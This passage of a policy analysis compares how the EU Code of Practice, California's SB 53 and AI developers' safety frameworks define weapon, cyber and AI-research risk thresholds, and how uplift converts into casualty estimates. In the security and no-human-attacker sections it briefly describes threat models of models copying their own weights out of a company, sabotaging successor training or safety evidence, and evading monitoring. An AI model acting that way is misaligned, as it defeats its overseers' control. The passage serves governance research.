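The provider chooses its own tiers and decides what makes a risk acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability of disaster or maximum number of deaths, but it requires the provider to justify how its tiers keep each systemic risk, and the overall risk from the model, acceptable.

A tier set too high could meet the formal conditions and still fail that requirement. Suppose a provider's only biological tier were a model's ability to design a new pandemic virus with no human help. The tier would describe a capability, the provider could devise a test for it, and perhaps no current model would have reached it. But a model far below that level could help an amateur produce a known pathogen, and the provider could not convincingly explain why that risk was acceptable.

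Before releasing a model, the provider must normally send the European AI Office a report with a detailed justification, the size of its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. The AI Office can challenge the reasoning. It can also run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

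### An attacker profile for theft, not misuse

The only outside attacker Samwald and colleagues describe in detail is someone who steals a model's weights. The thief can then remove the model's safeguards, so Measure 6.1 requires the provider to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should withstand.

The goal must cover "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as operations by non-state groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such a group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target company. The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled staff, industrial spies and the company's own models if they try to copy themselves outside the company. Providers must add any other attackers they expect, which for a leading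 developer would presumably include foreign intelligence services.

This profile is much more exact than OpenAI's "novice", because it fixes the group's size, skill, time and budget. But the Code uses it to set how strong a company's security must be, not how much help with a weapon is too much. For misuse, each provider invents its own profile to test its models against. The drafters could have written one for all of them, such as a single biology graduate with six months and €50,000.

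The security duties also depend on what is already available. They don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

### Reactions to the Code

The Code combines the outcome-based and actor-based approaches through the steps it requires. A provider has to estimate how severe the harm could be, define its tiers by capability, and justify the link between them. It therefore can't comply by only measuring how much its model helps novices, which gives no estimate of severity, or by only forecasting damage, which defines no tiers. The link can still be loose, since a provider may give "high impact" as its estimate and need not include that estimate in its tiers.

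Supporters consider the procedure better than what companies did voluntarily. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the requirement for qualified outside evaluators because companies had long evaluated their own models. Outside evaluation matters a good deal when the company also sets the standard its model must meet. However, a provider that searches early and finds no suitable evaluators can proceed without them if it takes the extra uncertainty into account. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and suggested that it could shape expectations elsewhere.

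Others worry that the Code relies too heavily on industry practice. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) argues that emerging best practices in AI safety often neglect health, safety and fundamental rights, or treat them as purely technical matters. The four specified risks partly support this concern, because they mention fundamental rights only as something manipulation could undermine. A provider that wants to treat threats to fundamental rights as a separate systemic risk has to identify that risk through its own search. When enforcement began, however, the Commission publicly listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, according to Help Net Security.

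The Code is voluntary, and the French law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act*, finds it "regrettable in a way" that companies such as Meta are free not to sign. The firm reports that the Commission has announced stricter controls for companies that don't sign, and ALLAI expects signatories to face fewer audits and simpler requests for information.

The complaint that the Code is burdensome is partly right. Providers should allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and they generally have to update the report on their most capable models every six months, though smaller companies can give less detail in their reports. The hardest requirement may be to define a measurable risk tier for manipulation before researchers have agreed on how to measure it. Providers would still have to do this work if the Code set a fixed harm figure.

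### Guidance and revisions in 2026

The Code's text appears unchanged since July 2025, but the AI Office has begun to narrow how companies can use it. The Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office took the position that providers may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses generally let a company judge a model by the risk it adds beyond what other available models already pose.

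The Office also explained that providers' risk assessments can include data on how people actually use a model. This data could correct a mistaken scenario, for example if a provider had planned for lone amateurs but found that organised groups were making the suspicious requests.

In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal interpretation of the part of the Code on who inside a company should own, monitor and check systemic risk. It relies on the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and doesn't set out what makes a risk systemic. A similar study of the phrase "significantly lowering the barriers" would be more useful for comparing one provider's tiers with another's.

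The EU's main legislative change of the year seems to have left the definition of systemic risk unchanged. The amendments that Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes mainly postpone duties for high-risk AI systems and ban tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The Commission will invite signatories to sign any revised version, and they can withdraw at any time.

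## Which actors do developers' thresholds name, and how much harm do they assume?

Developers' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons usually describe a person or group by skill, resources or both, and specify the help a model would have to give them. Thresholds for cyberattacks and automated AI research often name no actor. Figures for the amount of harm are less common. OpenAI gives one, far above California's, in a footnote rather than in its thresholds.

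By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies of this kind, and nine of them set capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table's wording for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft dates from that report. Anthropic's comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, and OpenAI's from its April 2025 framework. Amazon's comes from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares developers' terms one by one. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

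| Developer and level | Actor | Help or ability | Weapon or attack | Scale of harm in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replaces scarce, world-leading specialists | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
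| OpenAI, biology High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | None |
| OpenAI, biology Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enables the expert to develop a threat, or completes the production cycle alone | Novel threats; also regulated ones if the model works alone | Comparable to the most dangerous class of agents, for the expert route |
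| OpenAI, cyber High | Nobody | Automates whole operations, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Reasonably hardened targets, for whole operations | None |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Nobody | Develops exploits alone, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal | Hardened targets, including critical systems | None |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift over a baseline without generative AI | CBRN threats | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
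| Meta, outcome 1 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Success at complex laboratory work | Known biological or chemical weapons | Medium impact |
| Meta, outcome 2 | Well-resourced, highly skilled groups | Larger-scale production, or improvement of a weaker agent | Biological weapons equivalent to known agents | High impact |
| Meta, outcome 3 | A group with extensive resources | Meaningfully faster development | Novel biological agents | High impact |
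| Microsoft, High | A PhD-level expert, or someone with a general science education | Meaningful uplift | Novel CBRN threats for the expert, known ones for the other person | None |
| Microsoft, Critical | An expert, or a low-skilled person | Meaningful uplift for the expert, much lower barriers for the low-skilled person | Highly dangerous novel threats for the expert, known ones for the low-skilled person | None |
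| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | Interactive instruction, with uplift beyond public sources | A CBRN weapon | None |

Microsoft's levels depend on the skill of the person being helped and whether the weapon is new. Helping a PhD-level expert with a known weapon counts as Medium. The level rises to High if the weapon is new, or if the person has only a general science education. It reaches Critical if someone with little skill could develop and deliver a known weapon.

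Companies can therefore assign different risk levels to the same test result. Suppose a model enabled people with no scientific training to make and release a known pathogen. Microsoft would rate it Critical. OpenAI would presumably rate it High, because its Critical level requires a model that can either help an expert create a novel threat or carry out the whole process itself.

xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control. METR notes that xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. A benchmark score is easy to compare with a fixed limit, but the developer still has to work out which people a model with that score could help.

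### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds are often called CB-1, for non-novel weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones, although the current policy uses only the descriptions.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold requires that a model help someone both make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, while OpenAI's High threshold requires only that a novice can create the threat. If a model could teach a science graduate to grow a pathogen but not to spread it, it could reach OpenAI's threshold and remain below Anthropic's.

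CB-1 also covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The May 2025 version, as METR quotes it, described the same people but set no condition about damage, and it included radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has therefore added a damage condition to a threshold that was based only on the actor.

The outcome in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold differs from the one in California's SB 53. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. A weapon that could kill 60 people would exceed SB 53's harm figure, but Anthropic could reasonably treat it as too small for CB-1.

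CB-2 describes the attacker and the model's help in more detail. Anthropic assumes that the main barrier to making a novel weapon is a shortage of expertise, which perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of those specialists. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading international programmes. With the model's help, the team must be able to complete the whole project, from designing the agent and checking that it works to formulating and spreading it.

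Anthropic compares this with what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools available in 2021. If both companies applied their baselines to the same attacker, a model as helpful as the best AI models of 2023 could provide uplift by OpenAI's measure but not by Anthropic's.

A footnote limits CB-2 to weapons that could cause events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The footnote has no number, but countries have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths, about 140,000 times SB 53's figure of 50.

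Anthropic has changed the attacker in this threshold more than once. In March 2025 it was a moderately resourced state programme. ConductAtlas, a third-party record of changes to AI companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that it was later a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic (2026) adopted the present approach in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic considers this a clarification, not a substantive change.

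The new test nevertheless looks harder to meet. A model that saved an expert team two years of work would surely have assisted the team, but under the current wording it would not reach the threshold if the team still had to recruit one of the world's leading specialists.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53 and other laws, describes tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's narrower *Responsible Scaling Policy* currently has no separate threshold for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons.

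### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's High threshold in biology mainly concerns how often attacks might happen. The *Preparedness Framework* links it to more likely and more frequent terrorism by non-state groups using known agents.

A model can reach the Critical level in two ways. The first is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the top risk class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI says such agents combine high mortality with easy transmission, and warns that spreading the ability to create them could cause millions of deaths. The second involves no human actor and requires that the model, when connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention.

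These levels leave out some help for experts. A model that makes it easier for a trained microbiologist to produce a known pathogen, but doesn't help novices and can't do the work alone, meets neither description. OpenAI's earlier scheme had a Medium level for such cases. According to METR, OpenAI placed o1-preview and o1-mini at that level because they could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats.

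In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. The threshold doesn't name an attacker because OpenAI is concerned about the volume of attacks. A criminal group that needs a skilled person for each intrusion can attack only so many companies at once, and automation removes that limit.

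A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, like Astra, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a single broad instruction. OpenAI worries that one person acting alone could then hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI mentions this lone attacker in explaining the risk, but not in the threshold itself.

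OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, adds an attacker to the lower cyber level. Its Tier 2 repeats most of the *Preparedness Framework*'s wording for High, but describes the help as substantial uplift to "small organizations". If only a large intelligence agency had the staff and computing power to use a model's hacking abilities, the model could be High under the *Preparedness Framework* without clearly reaching Tier 2.

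At either Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI was still using these thresholds in late October, despite the rewrite that Constantin reported in August.

### How large are the harms?

OpenAI's figures for severe harm are far larger than SB 53's. If "thousands" of people killed or gravely injured means at least 2,000, OpenAI's figure is at least about 40 times the statute's figure of more than 50. If "hundreds of billions" of dollars in economic damage means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's figure is at least about 200 times the statute's $1 billion.

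The ratio of the two dollar amounts is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's threshold covers economic damage and SB 53's covers property damage. If a cyberattack closed a country's ports for a month, the lost trade would count towards OpenAI's figure, but little more than the damaged equipment and data might count under SB 53. OpenAI also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under California's law if the other conditions applied, but it would be too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it set a high bar to give the gravest risks proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

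The definition in OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same sum of money but was less precise about the number of people, referring to the severe harm or death of "many individuals".

The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a figure much closer to California's, covering risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The figure omits the serious injuries that SB 53 includes, but it is only one example within a broader definition. The framework's second CBRN tier repeats the novice threshold almost word for word. OpenAI therefore applies the same biological threshold with a harm figure of thousands in one document and about 50 in the other, which suggests that the figure had little influence on where the company set the threshold.

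The harm figure has more influence on which risks OpenAI tracks. A capability must meet five criteria to qualify for a threshold. It must have a plausible route to harm, the harm must be severe, and testers must be able to measure the capability. The outcome must also be impossible to achieve with existing tools, whether at that scale, by that attacker or at that cost. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible.

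OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because, OpenAI said, persuasion risks don't fit its specific definition of severe harm. The first version had a Critical level for a model whose content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes this explanation and finds it unconvincing. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

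Google DeepMind names both an actor and a scale of harm in one threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Because the harm is "expected", the company has to consider probability as well as severity. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation that also refers to expected harm at severe scale. The company does not quantify "severe" in either threshold.

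Meta first identifies catastrophic outcomes, writes threat scenarios that could produce them, and then considers how much a model would help someone carry out a scenario. The actors come from these scenarios and include a small cell of moderately skilled people who learn to perform complex laboratory procedures reliably. Meta ranks the weapons as medium or high impact, but its thresholds include no casualty figure for either.

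Meta's highest threshold also sets a demanding causal test, since a model reaches it only if the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Meta has promised to stop development if it can't reduce the risk of such a model. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Meta's baseline includes textbooks, the internet and existing AI. If a competitor had already released an equally helpful model, Meta could conclude that its own added little. OpenAI couldn't conclude this, because its baseline is fixed at 2021.

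### Why developers describe attackers

When a threshold describes a type of attacker, testers can recruit people who fit the description. METR reports that Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly through uplift trials with novices. Testers cannot run a comparable trial for a threshold defined as harm to 50 people.

Describing attackers also helps developers notice progress before the most worrying stage. OpenAI's models could help experts make plans involving known threats before they could help novices much. By the time of deep research, OpenAI judged that versions of the system without safeguards were close to giving novices meaningful help. A casualty forecast might have barely changed between the two findings, because the weapon was the same.

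The type of attacker also affects how many people could misuse a model. Millions of people have an undergraduate science degree. Very few of them would want to build a weapon, but the same proportion of the few hundred specialists Anthropic has in mind would be far fewer people. Developers therefore treat help for novices as serious even when experts could already make the same weapon.

The safeguards needed also depend on the attacker. A chemistry student will probably try to trick a public chatbot into answering, while a foreign intelligence service might steal the model's weights. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is useful against the student but does little against an intelligence service running its own copy of the model.

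In May 2025 Anthropic used this reasoning to narrow its security standard, which no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The danger it had in mind depended on many people getting access to an unprotected model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft. In its view, the few employees able to steal the weights did not change that risk much.

Anthropic's current policy recommends stricter safeguards against stronger attackers. At CB-1, a developer should show that individual users and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should also make jailbreaks difficult and prevent opportunistic theft of the weights. At CB-2, the safeguards should also withstand well-staffed groups, which would probably require roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For automated AI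 research, the policy adds top-tier states and the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, to the attackers considered.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them regardless of what competitors do. At CB-2, it plans to apply at least its existing protections to a wider range of uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. A developer can therefore describe the attacker precisely and recommend demanding measures without committing itself to equally demanding ones.

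### How clear are "novice" and "meaningful"?

Much of this wording is vague, and the differences between the actor descriptions alone are enough to change a result. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which would include a computer science graduate who has never done laboratory work. OpenAI requires a "relevant" background, which might exclude that person. The framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, refers to someone with only introductory biology experience.

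Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" are harder to interpret, because they describe how much help a model must give to meet a threshold. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task from 4% to 9%. Under OpenAI's wording, one company could defensibly conclude that the model meets the threshold because success more than doubled, and another that it does not because 91% of novices still failed.

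Uncertainty remains even after a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High standard for safeguards "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frameworks also differ in how often companies test and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold.

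Developers defend flexible wording mainly by arguing that the science is still unsettled. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds can be applied across different models and contexts while methods of assessing frontier AI risk are still developing. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. It said that a test chosen early might miss a new risk or trigger safeguards too soon, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

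This is a good reason not to fix a particular test score in a policy for several years, but a weaker reason to leave "significantly" undefined, since a company could publish a provisional figure and revise it. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its policy, noting that flexibility allows two developers to have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It suggests that independent bodies should eventually judge developers' arguments.

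OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Because its automated tests are only proxies, it also consults experts and uses outside evaluations before reaching an overall judgement. This caution makes an unclear threshold safer if OpenAI applies it consistently, but outsiders still can't predict from the threshold's wording whether OpenAI will decide that a model has crossed it.

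Another approach is to divide each threshold into parts that reviewers can check separately, which would at least show where two companies disagreed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* has separate criteria for expert instruction, material uplift and an actor who is not a subject-matter expert, among others. It finds that OpenAI's wording identifies the actor explicitly but only partly meets the criterion for expert instruction, because it mentions access to expert knowledge but not the quality of the teaching.

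Common definitions would still need evidence to support them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes shared thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, but does not recommend a number for biology. It identifies the evidence still needed to defend a minimum standard. An industry-wide figure for "meaningful" help would therefore be partly arbitrary for now, but it could make companies' results easier to compare.

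### Thresholds with no human attacker

Developers also set thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research. These thresholds don't specify an attacker, a weapon or a number of casualties. Developers worry that rapid progress could bring all the other dangers before companies are prepared for them.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineering assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by a superhuman AI research scientist, or by a generation of improvement that takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, with progress continuing at that speed for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

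Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways. One is for its models to be able to fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for the pace of AI progress to double, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic compares the new pace with the one it would otherwise have expected and the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI contributed much to the work.

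Doubling the rate of progress squares a year's gain, because gains multiply. Suppose a year normally brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms, which together multiply effective computing power by 9. At twice the rate, one year brings two years' progress and multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress, since progress may not rise in proportion to the work put in.

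Anthropic revised this threshold again in July 2026. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI were doing so much research that progress would be far slower without it, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress were declining. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define in a measurable way. In February, it had already described its assessments for an earlier version as more subjective than it would like.

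Other thresholds cover harm caused by the model itself. One of Anthropic's applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. In the near term, such sabotage would most likely happen at an AI company, where a model could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety.

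OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control, based on how well a model can work alone and evade monitoring. A model at the highest tier surpasses leading human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring its reasoning can't reliably show whether it is escaping control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially.

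## Can help to a given actor be converted into deaths and dollars?

Converting an actor-based threshold into a harm figure takes three numbers, and tests of the model supply only one of them. Testers can measure how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success. They can't measure how many people would try in a given year, or how many successful attacks would be large enough to exceed the harm figure. The conversion is a multiplication:

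**added yearly risk ≈ attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × share of successes that exceed the harm figure**

The result is roughly the extra probability that at least one such attack happens in a year. The approximation works well as long as that probability is small.

In a hypothetical example, two groups a year attempt an attack with a weapon. Each has a 0.5% chance of success without the model and a 2.5% chance with it, a rise of 2 percentage points. Of the attacks that succeed, 40% kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, the threshold in California's SB 53, and 5% harm more than 1,000, which is closer to the scale at which OpenAI defines severe harm. The added risk is 2 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 1.6% a year for the lower threshold and 2 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.2% for the higher one.

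| Attempts per year | Added yearly risk, more than 50 casualties | Added yearly risk, more than 1,000 casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 (one every five years) | 0.16% | 0.02% |

A yearly risk of 1.6% amounts to about a 15% chance of an attack over ten years, while 0.16% amounts to less than 2%. The two rows of the table differ only in the assumption about attackers, since the model and the help it gives are the same in both.

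An added risk of harm also can't be converted back into help to a given actor. An added risk of 1.6% could come from two novice attempts a year whose chance of success rises by 2 points. If the same share of attacks exceeded 50 casualties, it could also come from one attempt every ten years by trained specialists whose chance rises by 40 points. The two cases are equivalent under SB 53's harm figure, but OpenAI's High threshold in biology covers only the novices.

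The formula assumes that the model changes only the chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a fuller version, which subtracts the total risk without the model from the total risk with it. If the model in the example also led a third group to try each year, the risk at the lower figure would be 3 × 0.025 × 0.40 = 3%. Subtracting the original 0.4% leaves an added risk of 2.6% instead of 1.6%.

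### How much does a model raise the chance of success?

An attacker usually has to get through several stages. The imaginary 0.5% could be the product of a 50% chance of finding the right information, a 10% chance of acquiring the practical skill, and a 10% chance of obtaining the materials without being stopped. A model that supplied perfect information would only double the overall chance, to 1%. To reach 2.5%, it would also have to raise the chance of acquiring the skill from 10% to 25%.

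*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* makes the same general point about biology, where even a great deal of help with information may not matter much while the physical stages remain difficult. It also warns that when attackers can choose between several routes through a stage, a calculation based on one route underestimates their chances.

The most direct evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks for five tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group each sample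 came from.

Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

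In the example, a 1.4-fold increase would raise the chance of success from 0.5% to 0.7% and add 0.16% a year at the lower harm figure. A 2.6-fold increase, near the top of the interval, would add 0.64%. The example's fivefold increase is far above the interval. But a ratio measured on laboratory tasks may not hold for a whole attack. Hong and colleagues left out two of the hardest parts, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

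The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect on the core tasks. Few participants finished them, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, so more of them might have finished with more time. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Later models are considerably more capable than those of mid-2025, and the trial can't show how much they would help.

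On computer-based tasks, by contrast, models can enable people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). But in an earlier RAND trial, described in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), 45 participants wrote attack plans, and those with a language model did not score significantly higher than those with only the internet.

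These findings can all be correct because they concern different stages of an attack and different generations of models. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the questions in many biology tests, and that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A developer that treated a model's expert-level test scores as a measure of how much it raises a novice's overall chance of success would probably overestimate the risk.

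### How often would anyone try?

The number of attempts is harder to estimate, because no developer can run a trial to test whether people are willing to commit mass murder. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is one of the most detailed efforts to estimate it. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. He estimates the yearly risk that an individual or group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

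Righetti's estimate of how often science and engineering graduates would try depends on the comparison he uses. Past cases of people seeking such weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates, while other rare kinds of violence suggest about 0.1. He settles on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, so the tenfold cut in the imaginary example is modest by comparison.

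Better records would help only partly. For one poison, public reports imply about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year actually intended to use it. The police may stop a plot without publicising it, and other would-be attackers give up unnoticed. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a long-term average is a poor guide to next year. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information may be able to narrow the range.

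The number of attempts may also depend on the model. Someone who expects a year's work to have a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months' work to have a 20% chance. Righetti therefore doubles the attempt rate among graduates in his scenario with more capable AI. The doubling is a judgement, since nobody has measured how potential attackers respond to better tools.

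### What experts forecast

Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a laboratory and helps with planning an attack. The number of people able to make the virus rises about elevenfold, but the risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05% a year. He then asked six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, to review the model and give their own estimates.

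The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

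| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk without the added AI capability | Yearly risk with it, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, started deliberately by one to five people | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |

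The estimates are not independent, so their similarity is less reassuring than it looks. Righetti's reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters because they had given good responses in its survey. The two projects also covered different events. The institute's baseline is higher than Righetti's even though its death threshold is ten times as high, which makes sense only if its participants considered more kinds of attacker or accident, or were more pessimistic.

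Righetti's reviewers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Some gave ranges that didn't overlap. Uncertainty grew with each step, from about a factor of 10 for the number of potential attackers to about 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt forecasts of uplift in particular. Before the results were known, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Both groups did much worse, and the predicted benefit didn't appear. Forecasters can also underestimate the models themselves. Most participants in the institute's survey did not expect AI to beat human experts on the virology test until after 2030, although it had already done so.

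There is even less evidence for the share of successful attacks that exceed a given harm figure. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019. No attack in that count therefore killed more than 50 people, so the record can't show how often a more capable attacker would. He estimates a 20% chance that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people, but his reviewers were divided over whether a suitable known virus exists. These forecasts count only deaths, while SB 53 also includes serious injuries.

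The harm figure a regulator chooses can change which group of forecasters seems more worried about bioweapons. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Experts in biological risk expected more bioweapon attacks that killed at least 1,000 people than superforecasters did, but fewer that killed at least 100,000.

### From deaths to dollars

In Righetti's main scenario, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values each of the 12,000 extra deaths at about $8.75 million, a figure the US government uses to weigh the costs and benefits of safety measures. The total is roughly $100 billion a year.

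At the same rate, SB 53's two harm figures are not equivalent, because 50 deaths would be worth about $440 million and $1 billion would be worth about 114 deaths. The conversion would make no difference in court, because the statute's dollar figure covers only property.

Righetti concludes that his scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but that definition describes how bad an event is, while his $100 billion figure is an average over many years. By his estimate, about 99 years in 100 would have no such epidemic, and the harm in the remaining year would probably be far greater than $100 billion. His conclusion still holds because every epidemic he counts kills more than 10,000 people, which exceeds both OpenAI's figure and California's. The choice of harm figure matters much more for weapons that might injure 60 or 600 people.

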